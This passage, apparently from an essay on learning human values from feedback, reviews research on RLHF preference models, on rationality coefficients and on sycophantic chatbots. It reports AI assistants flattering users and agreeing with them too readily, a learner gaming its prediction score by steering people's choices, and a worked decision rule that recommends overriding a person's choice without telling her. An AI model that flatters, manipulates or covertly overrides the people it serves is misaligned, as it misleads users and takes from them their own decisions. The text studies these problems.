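Other researchers have tried to make people's answers fit the learner's model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used a simple game in which a delivery vehicle loses one point per move, gains one per coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. People watched pairs of short paths and said which they preferred. A learner can assume, for example, that people compare the points collected along each path, or that they compare how far each path falls short of the best possible play.

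Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal, so the best total is 50 − 10 = 40. One path picks up a coin in three moves but ends 13 moves from the goal. The other heads straight for the goal.

| | Points so far | Best possible total from here | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path with the coin | −3 + 1 = −2 | −2 + 50 − 13 = 35 | 5 |
| Path towards the goal | −3 | −3 + 50 − 7 = 40 | 0 |

A person who thinks ahead prefers the second path. But if the learner assumes that she compares points collected, the coin is the only difference it takes into account, so it will infer that she dislikes coins.

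Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways to make people's answers fit one model or the other more closely. In the first experiment, with 124 people, they displayed either the points collected or the shortfall beside each path, without telling people to use the figure. People's answers then fit the model that uses the displayed figure better than a control group's answers did. The experiment was only a demonstration, because a real learner does not have the points in advance.

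In the second experiment, researchers taught people to calculate one of the two figures and choose by it, with ten people in each group. Their answers again fitted the intended model better. Learners that used the shortfall model also recovered good reward functions more often from the answers of the group trained on that model. But learners that compared points did relatively poorly with answers from people trained to compare points, so a better fit did not guarantee better learning.

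In a related test, people played a new game with a spaceship after the training. Those who had learned to add up points still did so, but those who had learned the harder shortfall calculation did not apply it reliably and reported more trouble concentrating. In the third experiment, the researchers changed only the wording of the question, which helped for some models and settings but not others.

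The method suits cases where people have misunderstood the question. All the players knew what each event was worth, so the training could change how they answered without changing what they were supposed to want. Outside a game, nobody can assign people their values in advance. If designers trained raters to choose by expected utility, a follower of Allais might learn to give answers that the Boltzmann model explains perfectly, and the learner would have no evidence of her concern for security. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not study attitudes to risk, but they suggest that similar methods could be extended to those attitudes.

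### A separate level of rationality for each kind of feedback

A learner can also keep people's answers unchanged but treat some kinds as less reliable than others. In the Boltzmann model, this means giving each kind its own β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* compares three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, in which a person performs the task; comparisons between two finished attempts; and emergency stops, in which a person halts a robot partway.

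To estimate each β, the researchers gave people a known goal and measured how well their feedback served it. Suppose that, under such a goal, a woman picks the better of two finished routes 95 per cent of the time when the gap is one unit. When she steers, she makes the better of two turns with the same gap only 62 per cent of the time. Then:

Comparisons: β = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.9

Steering: β = ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.5

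Suppose one reward function favours the option a person chose by one unit, and another favours the alternative by one unit. Her choice shifts the odds between them by 19 to 1 if she was comparing options, but by only 1.6 to 1 if she was steering. A learner that used the comparison coefficient of 2.9 for both would treat a single steering mistake as 19-to-1 evidence for the wrong values.

In simulations on small grids, estimating β, the measure of how rational people are, worked much better than setting it to 1 when people made many errors. Estimating β also changed which kind of feedback the learner should ask for. It learned most from demonstrations when people were highly rational, but more from comparisons when they made many errors, because someone choosing between two options has fewer ways to give an uninformative answer.

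Seven people then tried a similar task with deliberately slippery steering controls. Using the estimated β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people already answered almost perfectly. The gain was largest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. Seven people is a very small sample, and the method works only for goals that people can adopt on request.

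Designers could extend the idea by estimating a separate β for first choices, informed choices and ratings in hindsight. That would help if informed choices were simply less noisy. It would not correct for an argument that shifts many people's choices in the same direction, because β describes only random error. In the simulations, estimating β gave no improvement for people who were systematically too optimistic.

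### Flattery as a test case

Many AI assistants are sycophantic, meaning they flatter users and agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. The flattering chatbot left participants about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and 10 per cent less willing to make amends, yet participants trusted it more and were keener to use it again. A value learner that took their approval of the chatbot at face value would conclude that people want to be told they are right.

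Users can be less satisfied with an assistant that puts accuracy before agreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one version of a model this instruction. When a simulated user pressed it to accept false answers, it was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the instruction. In a separate test, 398 people each discussed policies or emails with one of four versions. Those who had the accurate version found it less respectful and less satisfying. It did not produce better emails, so they may have seen little benefit from its accuracy.

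But people do not always want more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave some of their 1,500 participants an ordinary chatbot, which was already flattering, and others a much more flattering version. Those given the more flattering version found it less useful and less enjoyable. Naveed and Fain also found that extra flattery did not raise their model's ratings.

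Researchers could test whether people regard their liking for flattery as a mistake by having them rate an assistant, telling them that it flatters them, and having them rate it again. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on separate groups in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. All 2,610 participants discussed a personal conflict with the same flattering chatbot. Some saw no label, some saw a banner saying that it was an AI, and others saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth group saw the same warning with an added statement that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

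The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again, but by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. People who saw the warnings felt just as understood, and the warnings did not reliably change how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. The warnings could still have had a small effect on how right people felt. People may have lowered their ratings because the banner implied that they should.

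The warnings therefore changed what people thought of the advice more than they changed its influence. A learner that relied on ratings given after a warning would get slightly more critical ratings, but the raters might still hold the beliefs that the flattery had encouraged.

Some people would probably defend their preference. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 55 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who could no longer trust ChatGPT's judgement of their work, and others who valued its support.

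A single approval score does not separate wishes a person would stand by from mistaken beliefs. After a quarrel, for example, a woman may want to feel understood and stand by that wish, but she may also be wrong about who was at fault. Designers could ask her to rate the assistant's listening and its advice separately, and to rate the advice after she has seen how it turned out.

### When the learner also does the informing

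A learner that explains a bias to someone may change that person's values while trying to discover them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people said which way they were leaning on a decision, and some then talked to a chatbot before choosing. The chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for their side than against it. Even so, the conversations brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers who made predictions beforehand expected the conversations to move them further apart.

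Some of this movement was learning, because people's answers became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. But the experiment also included decisions with no correct answer, such as how much money to share with someone else, and the researchers found no significant difference in convergence between the two kinds of task. For these decisions, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot supplied a consideration the person had missed or replaced the person's view with another. A value learner that recorded only the final choices would count its own influence as part of the person's values.

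Training can reward such influence without anyone intending it. Liang and colleagues argue that training a chatbot on immediate ratings rewards it for making people's expectations too optimistic. Similarly, a learner rewarded for correctly predicting informed choices can score better by making those choices easier to predict. For instance, it might show everyone only Savage's argument and then predict that they will follow the sure-thing principle.

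As a safeguard, the learner can present arguments on both sides. This did not make people less likely to switch in Kruse's experiment, but it stops the learner from picking which side to argue for. The learner can also vary the order of the arguments and repeat the question weeks later, to see whether the answer depended on what the person had read last.

How a learner asks about a choice also matters. Nielsen and Rehbeck's revision screen had no default answer, and Herweg et al. and Benjamin et al. asked people about consistent choices as well as inconsistent ones. A learner could ask about consistent choices to measure its own influence. If people often revise them, the questions themselves are probably causing the revisions.

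Reversible help limits the damage when the learner is wrong. Suppose that a person loses 2 units if she undoes an unwanted change and 10 if she doesn't. If her original choice has a 0.30 chance of being a mistake, being able to undo the change cuts the expected loss from overriding her from 7.0 to 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, which is less than the 3.0 from leaving her choice alone. But this assumes that she notices the change and reverses it. If half of the people who dislike the change never undo it, the average loss from a wrong override is 6, and the expected loss rises to 4.2, back above 3.0. In the experiments, people left many conflicts unresolved, so designers should not assume that people who leave a change in place agree with it.

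When someone disowns a choice but keeps repeating it, the learner has better authority to act if that person has chosen a commitment herself. The walker might ask her phone on Sunday to route her away from the doughnut shop all week. She should still be able to cancel, perhaps with a few hours' notice so that she can't do it on impulse. Almost half of the revisions by the farmers in Malawi moved money to the later date, so a commitment they couldn't cancel would have blocked many changes that had nothing to do with temptation.

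### The case for leaving choices alone

One objection to intervening is that the decision rule looks more precise than it is. The chance of a mistake in branch independence could be 9 per cent or close to 100 per cent, depending on the experiment, and it is hard to justify overriding people on such evidence. People may also mind when someone else decides for them, even if the decision is right.

The rule can take into account people's wish to choose for themselves. Suppose only half a unit is at stake, as with a trivial purchase, and the chance of a mistake is 0.79. The expected loss is 0.40 units from leaving the choice alone, 0.11 from overriding it and 0.58 from asking. Under the rule, the system should therefore override the person without telling her. If she also loses one unit whenever the system decides for her without permission, the expected loss from overriding rises to 1.11, and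 leaving the choice alone becomes best. For small decisions, respect for people's wish to choose can outweigh a high probability that they are wrong.

A mistaken theory about bias does more harm in an assistant used by hundreds of millions of people than in a friend who advises a few, because the assistant can push all its users in the same direction. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a chatbot made people's choices more alike even though it mostly supported what they were already inclined to do. A chatbot built to correct people might reduce the variety of their choices much further, including differences they would defend.

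These objections are strongest when a person has already chosen and the system only has to carry out her choice. It can buy what she ordered without deciding whether she was biased. The objections are weaker when the system has to choose for her in a new situation, because she hasn't made a choice it can follow. An assistant planning the walker's route can take her past the doughnut shop or around it, but either way it has to guess which of her earlier choices was the mistake.
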